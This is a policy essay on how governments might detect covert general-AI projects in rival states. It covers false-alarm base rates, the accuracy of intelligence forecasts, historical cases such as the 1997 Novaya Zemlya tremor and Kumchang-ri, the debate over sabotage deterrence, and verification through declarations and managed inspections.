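Classified army projects, the most likely false positives, can make the flags even less reliable. Suppose 40 of the 19,998 ordinary organisations are such projects and show each sign as often as a covert general-AI project does. Forty is too few to change the average rates of 1, 5 and 7 per cent much. But on average about 20 of the 40 will show all three signs, along with one covert general-AI project and perhaps 0.5 other organisations, so fewer than 5 per cent of the flags will be right.

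Measuring each sign's error rate separately, however accurately, would not reveal this problem. Zlotnick describes a similar problem in war warnings. "No invasion" covers both a neighbour at peace and a neighbour making threats it won't carry out. Once the threats have begun, only the second possibility is still plausible, and troop movements fit a bluff about as well as an invasion, so they barely change the odds. "Ordinary machine learning work" similarly covers both hospitals and army projects. Once an organisation has too many chips and no papers, the analyst should compare it with army projects rather than hospitals.

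Long checklists can also produce false alarms because many different combinations of signs count as a match. Pollanen imagines a surveillance system that records 1,000 signs, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of showing. The chance that an innocent person shows 15 particular signs is about 3 in 10³⁵, but a system that flags anyone who shows any 15 of the 1,000 will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocents. An analyst with 30 independent signs, each present in 5 per cent of ordinary organisations, would flag about 310 of the 20,000 if she required any five. If she had named the five beforehand, she would expect to flag none.

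Repeated observations of one sign overlap too. For example, if an analyst photographs a guarded gate every morning for a year, and the security there typically stays the same for a month, the 365 photographs count as only about six independent observations by Pollanen's rough method.

### Where the error rates could come from

No covert general-AI project has been publicly confirmed, so nobody can count how many such projects show a given sign. The false-positive rate is easier to estimate because ordinary organisations are plentiful. An agency could pick 500 at random and count how many have guarded buildings. Published error rates, such as those for software that detects training, don't measure how well a sign distinguishes covert general-AI projects from ordinary machine learning work.

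Nuclear weapons programmes are the obvious analogy. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) notes that international nuclear inspectors' models use a target of about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of material, and derives from this a 10 per cent miss rate for undeclared enrichment. That is a big step, because the 90 per cent is a target rather than a measured result and applies to material that inspectors already know about.

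The record of nuclear arms control verification is encouraging but sparse. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the strongest verification systems have had no known major failures, but they have faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker earlier systems did miss some. A system that caught all three violations it faced could still have a true detection rate as low as 37 per cent, since a system with that rate would catch all three about one time in 20. The record also omits any violations that nobody discovered.

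An agency could test its analysts by planting invented covert projects among real files and seeing how many they find. This would measure both kinds of error, although the planted projects would hide only in ways their inventors had thought of. The test also needs to be large. If analysts raise no false alarms on 100 ordinary files, the true rate could still be 3 per cent, which would mean about 600 false alarms from the chip check instead of 200. Zlotnick suggests replaying old crises, using only what analysts knew at the time. Testing on current events is fairer but slow, because on most days nothing surprising happens.

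Expert judgement is the quickest source. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could together track down 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000, more than nine times the 32,000 needed for the hidden training run calculated earlier. A small disagreement about the percentage therefore matters a good deal. The group says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

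Forecasting contests can show whose judgement to trust. We may never learn whether a country has a covert project, but contests can score forecasters on questions that will be settled, such as whether an institute will announce a product within a year. Forecasters who do well on many such questions deserve more weight when they estimate whether a covert project exists, though skill at predicting product launches may not carry over to finding secret laboratories.

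### How accurate intelligence judgements have been

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit. In 94 per cent of them, the analysts had rated the actual outcome more likely than not. The analysts were also well calibrated, and their main fault was underconfidence.

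These forecasts, however, were of common events, which the paper's figures imply happened either about 40 or about 60 per cent of the time. Analysts who were wrong about 6 per cent of the 20,000 organisations would raise about 1,200 false alarms. The share of correct answers is also a nearly useless score for something as rare as a covert project, because an analyst who declared all 20,000 innocent would be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

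Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite fault. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries, who made 63,130 judgements. Statements they thought 90 per cent likely to be true were true only 57 per cent of the time. They were also biased towards false positives. When Friedman asked some officials whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others the reverse, the two average probabilities should have added to 100 per cent. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the sum averaged 110 per cent. An official asked "Is this a covert project?" may therefore lean towards yes because of how the question is worded.

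Two minutes of reading about this overconfidence improved the officials' average error score from 0.291 to 0.274, where lower is better. They would still have done better by answering "50 per cent" to every question, which would have scored 0.250.

The two studies probably differ because the Canadians were specialists writing reports, while Friedman's officials were answering a quick survey on many subjects. Mandel and Barnes improved the Canadian forecasts by making them more extreme, whereas Friedman advises officials to move theirs towards 50 per cent. To know which correction to make, an agency needs a record of how accurate its own forecasts have been. Mandel and Irwin (2021) say in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't keep one.

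Judgements about secret nuclear programmes are closer to the analyst's problem, and the evidence on them is mixed. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, found that most forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons were too pessimistic. Alex Bollfrass compared Cold War estimates in government archives. He writes in Good Authority that American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. The findings may differ partly because Yusuf looked at predictions of which countries would get the bomb, while Bollfrass looked at how well agencies tracked existing programmes. Bollfrass also found that agencies did worse with large, complex programmes and with countries that produced nuclear energy, which suggests that a secret project inside a large AI industry would be hard to find.

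Nicholas Miller's study concerns intentions, which are what the AI analyst most needs to judge. His *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* scores 199 American judgements from 1957 to 1966 about whether countries would seek nuclear weapons. The counts in it allow a rough calculation of error rates:

| Period | When the country did seek them, judgement was "yes" | When it did not, judgement was "yes" | Likelihood ratio |
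|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 14 of 18 (78%) | 18 of 25 (72%) | 1.1 |
| 1960–66 | 43 of 56 (77%) | 8 of 100 (8%) | 9.6 |

In the 1950s, a judgement by American intelligence that a country had nuclear ambitions was almost no evidence that it did. Estimates had repeatedly and wrongly included Belgium, Canada, Sweden and others. By the 1960s, better judgement had removed most of the false alarms with hardly any loss of real cases, which an extra check cannot do. The numbers are small, and many of the judgements are about the same few countries. Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early mistakes, but an analyst looking for covert AI projects may not discover hers for many years.

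Even a likelihood ratio of 9.6 would be of little use on its own when covert projects are rare. Those analysts were judging a short list of plausible countries, and more than a third of their judgements concerned countries that did seek weapons. If there were two covert projects among 20,000 organisations, analysts with the same skill would be right about 0.1 per cent of the time when they flagged one.

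### What readers hear in "likely"

Analysts often report their conclusions in words, so readers have to guess the odds. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy took the phrase as favourable.

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent argued that the CIA should give fixed meanings to a few expressions of probability. In his example, a briefing officer states as fact that there is a new airfield at a certain place and says that it is "almost certainly" military. The officer then adds that it is "possible" that its owners will extend it, which could mean almost any odds.

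A fixed vocabulary helps readers understand what the analyst thinks, but it doesn't make her right. Some of Friedman's officials answered with standard phrases instead of numbers, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time. Words are also harder to combine than numbers, because "suspicious" can't be multiplied by "rather unusual". An analyst who works only in words may therefore never notice that an organisation with three worrying signs is still probably innocent.

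### The objection that the numbers are false precision

Critics of the CIA's trials said that analysts would never agree on exact likelihood ratios and that most of them think in words. Zlotnick answers that analysts who write in words disagree just as much, but less visibly, and that people have always put numbers on their doubts when they bet. He concedes that the mathematics can't correct a bad judgement about a single piece of evidence. The trials had mixed results. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, another CIA paper, calls its analysis of the Middle East less satisfying and less impressive than its other two studies.

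The critics are right that a figure like 59 per cent can mislead. A minister may remember it long after forgetting that someone made up the inputs. The analyst can reduce this danger by reporting a range and saying which assumption produces it:

| Assumption she changes | Share of flags that are right after all three signs |
|---|---|
| 2% or 10% of ordinary organisations stop publishing, instead of 5% | 78% or 42% |
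| 20 or 0.2 covert projects, instead of 2 | 94% or 13% |
| Missing papers and guarded buildings count as one sign | 13% |
| 40 army projects show the same signs as covert ones | 5% |

A range from 5 to 94 per cent is too wide to support an accusation, and writing "probably" instead would not narrow it. The table shows that measuring more exactly how often ordinary laboratories stop publishing would help a little, and that finding out how many classified army projects the country has would help far more.

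## What false alarms cost rival states

A government may accuse its rival even if its analyst puts the probability that a site houses a covert general-AI project somewhere between 5 and 94 per cent. If the site turns out to be used for ordinary machine learning work, an apology may not undo the damage, because the rival will already have reacted, perhaps in ways that leave both countries less safe.

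### Jervis and the security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma can be mild or lead to war, depending on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defense.

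| | Attack and defence look different | Attack and defence look alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Defending is easier** | Very stable | The dilemma exists, but states can protect themselves without greatly threatening others |
| **Attacking is easier** | No dilemma, though an aggressor is still dangerous | The most dangerous situation |

Suppose a peaceful country buys only fortress guns, which can't cross a border. Its neighbours can see that it is preparing for defence, and they would have some warning if it began buying tanks instead. If everyone relies on tanks, a frightened country and an aggressive one buy the same weapons, so their neighbours have to plan for the worst. When attacking is also easier than defending, waiting is risky, and even a peaceful country may want to strike first.

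General AI belongs in the right-hand column because outsiders can't easily tell a covert project from ordinary machine learning work. It belongs in the bottom row only if the first state to build it could quickly overpower the others, which specialists dispute.

### How a wrong accusation creates new suspicions

Suppose the weather institute with 3,000 chips really was renting out its spare capacity, but a foreign government accuses it of secretly building general AI. The institute's own government would probably ask what had attracted attention. It might then tell laboratories across the country to stop publishing details of their computers and to turn away foreign visitors. Those laboratories would all look more like covert projects to the accuser.

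If the accusation raised the secretive share of the 1,000 ordinary projects in the earlier example from 5 to 30 per cent, the accuser would have 250 new suspects even though no new covert project had started. An analyst who only counted suspects would report that the problem had grown sixfold. Her government might respond by speeding up its own AI programme, which would give the accused state a reason to start a secret project when it had none before.

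No one has documented the whole loop in AI, but parts of it happened with nuclear weapons. Fear of a German atomic bomb that never came helped start the American project, and news of the Western work then helped start the Soviet one. The Americans had good reason to worry, so even a reasonable mistake can have this effect.

False alarms also make later warnings less credible. In early 2022, several European governments doubted accurate American warnings that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, partly because earlier American claims about Iraqi weapons, including the aluminium tubes, had been wrong.

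### The Kara Sea tremor of 1997

On 16 August 1997, instruments in Russia and Scandinavia recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia had last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990. Russia had since signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, but had not ratified it.

American intelligence was already suspicious of the site. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) describes satellite photographs of test equipment going into holes in the ground, with cables running to nearby buildings. Russia's atomic energy minister had recently visited. The tremor also came close to 5 a.m. local time, which seemed to fit the punctuality of past Russian tests.

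But the seismic data pointed out to sea almost immediately, as the sequence of events shows.

| Date in 1997 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 August | Within about an hour, computers at a monitoring centre in Virginia place the tremor more than 60 miles from the islands and rule out the test site |
| 18 August | The CIA circulates an alert that Russia has probably conducted a nuclear test |
| 20 August | White House officials meet, and American diplomats then complain in Washington and Moscow |
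| 21 August | Norwegian scientists tell the Pentagon that the event was offshore |
| Late August | The accusation becomes public, and Russia denies it |
| Early September | A secret report by the CIA's committee accepts that the event was at sea and unconnected with the test site |
| 17 October | A White House official still calls the event "more likely than not explosive" |
| 4 November | The CIA says publicly that it was almost certainly not nuclear |

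The CIA's committee of about ten specialists had discarded the Russian and Swedish readings because it doubted the instruments' calibration. It concluded that the source was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert mistakenly placed the event definitely at the test site and gave the coordinates of an earlier Russian explosion.

Seismologists can check such a claim because a tremor sends out fast P waves and slower S waves, and the gap between their arrivals shows how far away it was. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* used this gap to place the source under the Kara Sea, over 100 km from the test site. It also found that the relative strength of the two waves matched earthquakes better than past nuclear tests. Ringdal (1997), working in Norway, independently confirmed the location but could not determine the depth.

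The Federation of American Scientists reported a strong consensus among experts in four countries that the event was a small earthquake. The CIA's outside panel agreed that it was not nuclear, but said the data were not enough to determine whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion.

The public correction came 80 days after the tremor, although the first computer analysis had taken only an hour. Some officials and scientists told Smith that the CIA and policymakers were reluctant to admit a mistake. The monitoring centre's director was due to present its findings at a scientific meeting in September, but the talk was cancelled after Defense Department officials objected. RFE/RL reported that Russia had demanded an apology.

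Russia said its work at the site consisted of weapons experiments without nuclear fission. The United States had carried out similar experiments in Nevada that summer, after rejecting a proposal to let international observers watch. Each country was doing work that the other could mistake for preparations for a nuclear test. Such a mistake could have had serious consequences, because the American law against further tests depended partly on Russia not testing.

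The episode also affected the US debate over ratifying the treaty. Opponents could point out that American intelligence had taken more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, while supporters could reply that the monitoring network had correctly located the tremor within an hour. Arms Control Today's *Testing the CTB Regime* took the supporters' view and blamed the CIA for casting unwarranted doubt on monitoring. A White House official argued that the confusion strengthened the case for the treaty, which provides for on-site inspections. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 to 48. Verification was one of the main objections, but it would be hard to show that this tremor changed any votes.

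An AI laboratory would find it harder to disprove a false accusation. In 1997, scientists in several countries had the same data and a physical test that could distinguish between the two explanations. No comparable test can distinguish a covert general-AI project from a commercial one. Coincidences are also inevitable when analysts watch enough events. The planned test-ban network was expected to sort through about 20,000 seismic disturbances a year, or 55 a day, and some of these will coincide by chance with unusual activity at a test site.

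### When scientists become suspects

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to catch people stealing secrets and technology for China. By December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* had found 77 cases against 148 people, nearly 90 per cent of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included a charge of economic espionage. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", usually an allegation that academics had failed to disclose links with China.

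About a quarter of the 148 defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted. The others weren't necessarily innocent, since some cases were still open and some defendants were abroad. But several prominent cases collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen of MIT the following January. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

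The programme also frightened many scientists who were never charged. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues reported a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. The most worried researchers may have been the most likely to respond, so these percentages may be too high for the whole group.

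Records of where scientists work suggest that some did leave. A Stanford brief reported that departures of China-born scientists rose by 75 per cent after the programme began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better jobs in China probably contributed too.

Chinese research suffered as well. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023) found that Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans published lower-quality work afterwards, though no less of it. Some American officials might count this as a success, but Ruixue Jia and colleagues found that American scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive after related investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research.

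False alarms that drive researchers away are particularly damaging in AI. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States. Driving these people away could strengthen China's programme. It would also deprive American analysts of colleagues who know what Chinese laboratories do and could explain why a project that looks suspicious is ordinary.

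In 1950 American officials accused Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at Caltech, of having been a communist. They never proved that he had spied, but they took away his security clearance and kept him from leaving the United States for five years. They then let him go to China, where he led the development of its missiles.

### Would threats of sabotage make states safer?

In early 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence based on sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect states to disable any rival AI project that threatens to give its owner overwhelming power, by methods ranging from interfering with training to bombing data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking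 because each could destroy the other in return.

A state following this approach would have to recognise a threatening project before attacking it. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can do this reliably (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, AI Frontiers, 2025). He imagines American analysts noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it is close to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. The United States then sabotages the service, and China retaliates.

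Arnold gives four reasons why such mistakes are likely:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable measures of progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 partly because better algorithms had reduced the resources it needed.
- A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can detect and interpret it.
- The work may be spread over many laboratories and sites, too many to watch closely.
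- Spying to check a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its methods, so the watching itself can raise tensions.

He also points out that a state afraid of sabotage has good reason to hide its progress or release false information about it. If each side expects the other to strike first, both have a reason to act on weak evidence.

Other critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work even if states could see each other's projects clearly. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue that a state gains little by giving in, since stopping its project would leave it about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. They also warn that a premature attack based on poor intelligence could lead to escalation. David Abecassis of MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, questions whether there is a usable red line for triggering sabotage.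 The proposed line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. He argues that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note that an attacked state may not know whom to blame, and doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when they are probably only months apart.

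Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would tempt frightened states to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A small lead could also become decisive if automating AI research let one country multiply its research effort. States have a motive to interfere, and for now they can, because leading AI projects have weak security, fragile supply chains and enormous data centres that are hard to bury.

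They reject RAND's description of threatened sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". They think a bid for total dominance deserves that description, and that sabotage in response can be self-defence. They expect other governments to accept this as the stakes become clearer, just as nuclear deterrence would have seemed absurd in 1930 but later became normal. Even an ally might object to a recursion, since its owner could lose control of the resulting AI.

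Hendrycks and Khoja also think that critics rely too much on the nuclear comparison. MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't require retaliation, and the victim doesn't even need to know who was responsible. A determined rival might carry on, but graduated sabotage could steer it away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection. States would begin with mild interference, explain what would bring a stronger response, and keep talking. Hendrycks and Khoja want these threats to lead to verified agreements, because they doubt that wary states would accept limits without a way to detect and stop cheating.

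On red lines, they answer that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. If that proves too optimistic, better monitoring would let states agree on an earlier line. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. But they concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, and that states would have to clarify any vague line through continuing talks.

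This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the rivalry. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives some support to the prediction behind MAIM about how states will behave. In its simplest game, both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other, so both do. The possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable. In the model, shared dangers such as losing control of AI could make cooperation possible.

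The reply is less convincing about false alarms. An intelligence recursion is a clear red line in theory, but an outsider would have trouble telling it apart from a software company's use of many coding agents. Starting with mild sabotage limits the harm from a mistaken attack, but an innocent victim would still learn that it needs to hide and protect its data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardens its projects and refuses to negotiate, others will have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. But a state that has been falsely accused and repeatedly sabotaged might do the same. Even commercial companies now have reason to protect their buildings, since Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Hardening is therefore weak evidence of a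 bid for dominance. If others treated it as confirmation, the secrecy caused by a false accusation would lead to more suspicion.

### The proposal to plan for intervention in China

The dispute became more practical on 27 August 2026, when the Washington think tank CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. The report recommends a scenario exercise in which American officials would work out when and how to prevent China from building general AI. It also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

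News coverage in September focused on the option of military strikes against Chinese data centres. The report discusses such strikes but, in a passage quoted by the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama*, calls them the most dangerous option and the most likely to cause a war. Its summary recommends studying intervention, alongside diplomatic talks with China and better ways to track progress in AI.

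Other parts of the report weaken the case for strikes. Stokes argues that general AI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. He says general AI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. He also acknowledges that its arrival might be gradual or impossible to observe. If so, nobody could tell when to carry out a plan to strike just before China succeeds.

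An exercise is much cheaper than an attack and could reveal these problems before a crisis. It would be more useful if the organisers sometimes made the suspected project innocent without telling the officials taking part. Otherwise the officials would only practise responding to real threats and never learn how easily they could attack a cloud company by mistake. Even planning carries a risk, though, because Chinese officials can read the proposal too and may decide to make their data centres harder to find.

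### The case for accepting many false alarms

Governments can also be too slow to believe a correct accusation. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected an accident at a secret weapons plant. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and several respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. By then the Soviet Union had spent nearly two decades running an illegal biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

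It never used those weapons in a war, so other countries survived their failure to identify the programme. Rivals that missed a general-AI project might have less chance to recover, and they would have no later chance to correct their mistake if the project gave one state a lasting advantage over every other. For this reason, although Arnold worries about false alarms, he describes a missed project as a potentially existential danger to the state that missed it.

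This is a strong argument for a sensitive screen. Suppose that every covert project an analyst finds can be stopped. A check is then worth using, despite its errors, if a missed project costs more than all the false alarms raised for each project found. The illustrative figures for 20,000 organisations give these break-even points:

| Covert projects in the country | False alarms per project found, using the chip check | Using all three signs |
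|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 111 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 1,111 | 7 |

With two covert projects, the chip check is worthwhile if missing one would be at least 111 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who expects general AI to decide the balance of power could easily believe that, especially if a false alarm means only a few days of extra work for an analyst. The stricter check produces far fewer errors but misses about half of the covert projects. If a single miss could be decisive, that may be far too many to miss for the sake of a shorter list of suspects.

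The calculation changes when governments act on the alarms in public. If a response has only a one in two chance of stopping a real project, all the numbers in the table double. The harm from each false alarm also depends on how many others target the same country, since 200 accusations against one country would damage relations more than 200 spread around the world. Repeated accusations might even lead that country to start the secret project that the accuser feared.

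The size of the possible loss does not justify every response. A rival government can make the same argument about American laboratories, and if both sides accept it, each has grounds to attack the other on slight evidence. An air strike on an innocent data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, so a false alarm might be as disastrous as a missed project. If the two errors are equally bad and a strike would certainly work, at least half of the strikes must hit real covert projects to avoid doing more harm than good. In the earlier example, a site showing all three signs has a 59 per cent chance of being a covert project, but that chance falls to 5 per cent once 40 classified army projects show the same signs.

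## Choosing a response to a doubtful case

A government that thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a foreign data centre houses a covert general-AI project can ask about the site in private, request a visit or impose sanctions, all of which are gentler than bombing it. Some responses need more evidence than others because they would do far more harm if the project turned out to be ordinary.

### How strong the evidence has to be

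If p is the probability that the project is covert, a response does more good than harm on average when:

- p × loss it prevents if the project is covert > (1 − p) × harm it does if the project is ordinary

In odds form, this becomes a rule for deciding:

- Act when the odds of guilt exceed the cost of acting wrongly ÷ the cost of wrongly failing to act.

The harm from wrongly failing to act is only the part that the response would have prevented. A polite question rarely stops a secret project, so failing to ask one does little harm. The figures in the table below are all illustrative, and they assume that a covert project left alone would do 1,000 units of harm to its rival.

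| Response | Harm if the project is ordinary | Loss prevented if it is covert | Odds needed | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private question | 1 | 50 | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| Inspection request | 30 | 300 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Sanctions | 200 | 200 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Sabotage | 2,000 | 500 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

A probability of 5 per cent (odds of 1 to 19) justifies a private question but none of the other responses in the table.

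The government asks who uses the site and gets an evasive answer. If covert projects are three times as likely as ordinary suspects to give one, the probability rises to about 14 per cent, which justifies requesting an inspection. If inspectors would find something wrong at 80 per cent of covert sites and 5 per cent of ordinary ones, a bad result would raise the probability to 72 per cent, enough for sanctions but still not for sabotage, and a clean result would lower it to 3 per cent. But if most of the ordinary suspects are classified army projects, they would be just as likely to be evasive, and the evasive answer would hardly change the probability.

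Someone who expects general AI to decide the balance of power will object that 1,000 units is far too low a figure for the loss. If the loss were 100,000 units and the harm from each response stayed the same, sabotage would be better than doing nothing if the probability were above 4 per cent. Compared with an inspection request, sabotage would prevent an extra 20,000 units of loss and do an extra 1,970 units of harm, so it would be the better choice only above about 9 per cent, and a 5 per cent suspicion would not justify it. A government should therefore compare a drastic response with the best milder one available, though that comparison is only as good as the guesses about what each would achieve.

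The rule is also useful when the analyst can give only a range. If her estimates run from 5 to 94 per cent, depending on her assumptions, a private question is justified anywhere in that range, but sabotage only near the top.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence had found a large underground complex under construction at Kumchang-ri, North Korea. It was about 25 miles from Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre. Four years earlier North Korea had agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to making bombs. Some American officials feared that the tunnels would hold a new reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium.

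North Korea denied this and at one point asked for $300 million to let the Americans look. After several rounds of talks, the two governments announced in March 1999 that an American team could visit in May and return later. The United States refused to call anything a payment, but at about the same time it promised help with growing potatoes and food aid that reports put at roughly 600,000 tons.

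The team found a large complex of empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained no reactor or plutonium plant, and that its size and layout were unsuitable for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon. A second visit in May 2000 did not change this conclusion.

The visit prevented a dispute over one site from destroying the 1994 agreement, which made it a bargain compared with a war. But it left several things unsettled:

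- **Purpose.** The inspectors established what the tunnels did not contain, but not what North Korea had dug them for. The State Department could not rule out some other nuclear use.
- **Timing.** Nine months passed between the newspaper report and the visit, so sceptics could say that North Korea had changed its plans or removed something.
- **Other sites.** North Korea was also interested in enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. In 2002 American officials accused it of running a secret enrichment programme, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

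An AI inspection would be harder than an inspection for a reactor. A reactor needs a suitable hall and a great deal of cooling, so engineers could rule one out by measuring the tunnels. Inspectors could not rule out a covert general-AI project in the same way, because a hall full of AI chips would suit a weather service equally well. The delay would also matter more, because a team that needs 90 days for a training run could finish three in nine months and copy the models elsewhere before inspectors arrived.

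### Explosions, earthquakes and the test-ban talks

In 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to check a ban on nuclear tests. Underground tests were difficult to identify because earthquakes also shake the ground. To tell the two apart, the scientists relied mainly on the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so every seismograph should first record a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which pushes the ground in some directions and pulls it in others.

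American underground tests later that year showed that this first movement was often too faint to read. The US government then paid for a large research programme, including more than a hundred standard seismograph stations around the world. Seismologists developed other tests:

- **Depth.** An event 50 km down must be an earthquake, because nobody can dig that deep.
- **Type of wave.** Some waves travel through the earth and others along its surface. A shallow earthquake typically produces surface waves about ten times as strong as those of an explosion whose deeper waves have the same strength.

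These methods improved over many years, but diplomats had to negotiate with what was available. Daley writes that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, rather than a seismologist's estimate, and the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. The treaty signed that summer banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

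Learning to recognise earthquakes would have helped the Americans far more than winning the argument over whether to allow three inspections or seven. If a year had 100 doubtful tremors and one was a secret test, seven random inspections would have a 7 per cent chance of finding it, and three would have a 3 per cent chance. If scientists could correctly dismiss 90 of the earthquakes, three inspections would have a 30 per cent chance.

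From 1976, a Group of Scientific Experts from many countries, including both superpowers, worked in Geneva on a shared monitoring system. They held large trials in which national stations exchanged and analysed real data. The verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty used much of their work. Daley takes this as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement. He adds that AI is developing too fast for another twenty-year effort, and that the group could build on existing arms control institutions.

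Unofficial work can start before governments reach an agreement. In 1986, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up American seismographs near the main Soviet nuclear test site, although the two governments had not agreed to such monitoring.

Seismologists could develop their tests by comparing known explosions with known earthquakes, but AI researchers have no confirmed covert projects to compare with ordinary ones. A joint trial could at least record the ordinary work. American and Chinese teams could run agreed workloads, such as weather forecasting, a shopping assistant and a group of automated research agents, on the same machines. Each team would then try to identify the other's workloads from limited measurements. The trial would probably not produce a reliable test for general AI, but it would show which ordinary projects cause the most false alarms.

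### Declarations and managed access for AI

A state can't easily prove what a project is for, but it can declare what it is running and let others check the declaration. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance. Monitors would check the declared runs, and any undeclared run above that size would violate the agreement. Both countries could keep developing AI, and each would have earlier warning of what the other was doing.

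Such an agreement would make the analyst's task much easier, because she would no longer have to work out the purpose of an undeclared run. She could also compare declarations with other records. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest looking for AI chip imports that far exceed what a region's declared facilities need, as UN inspectors did with Iraq's imports of growth medium.

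To check a declaration, inspectors may need managed access, in which the host limits what they see but still lets them check the disputed point. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose a few buildings at random. The treaty also lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice, but no member did so for more than 25 years after it took effect in 1997. A right to inspect may still deter cheating, but governments seem to consider an open accusation very damaging.

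At the weather institute with 3,000 chips, managed access might take four steps:

1. **Declaration.** The institute lists its chips, its customers and its largest training runs.
2. **Counting.** Inspectors count the chips in racks they choose at random, and check that the declared work accounts for all the computing the hall could do.
3. **Re-running.** They choose short stretches of past work at random. A small computer cluster that both sides trust repeats the work and reports only whether the results match.
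4. **Interviews.** They talk separately to staff and customers about what they ran.

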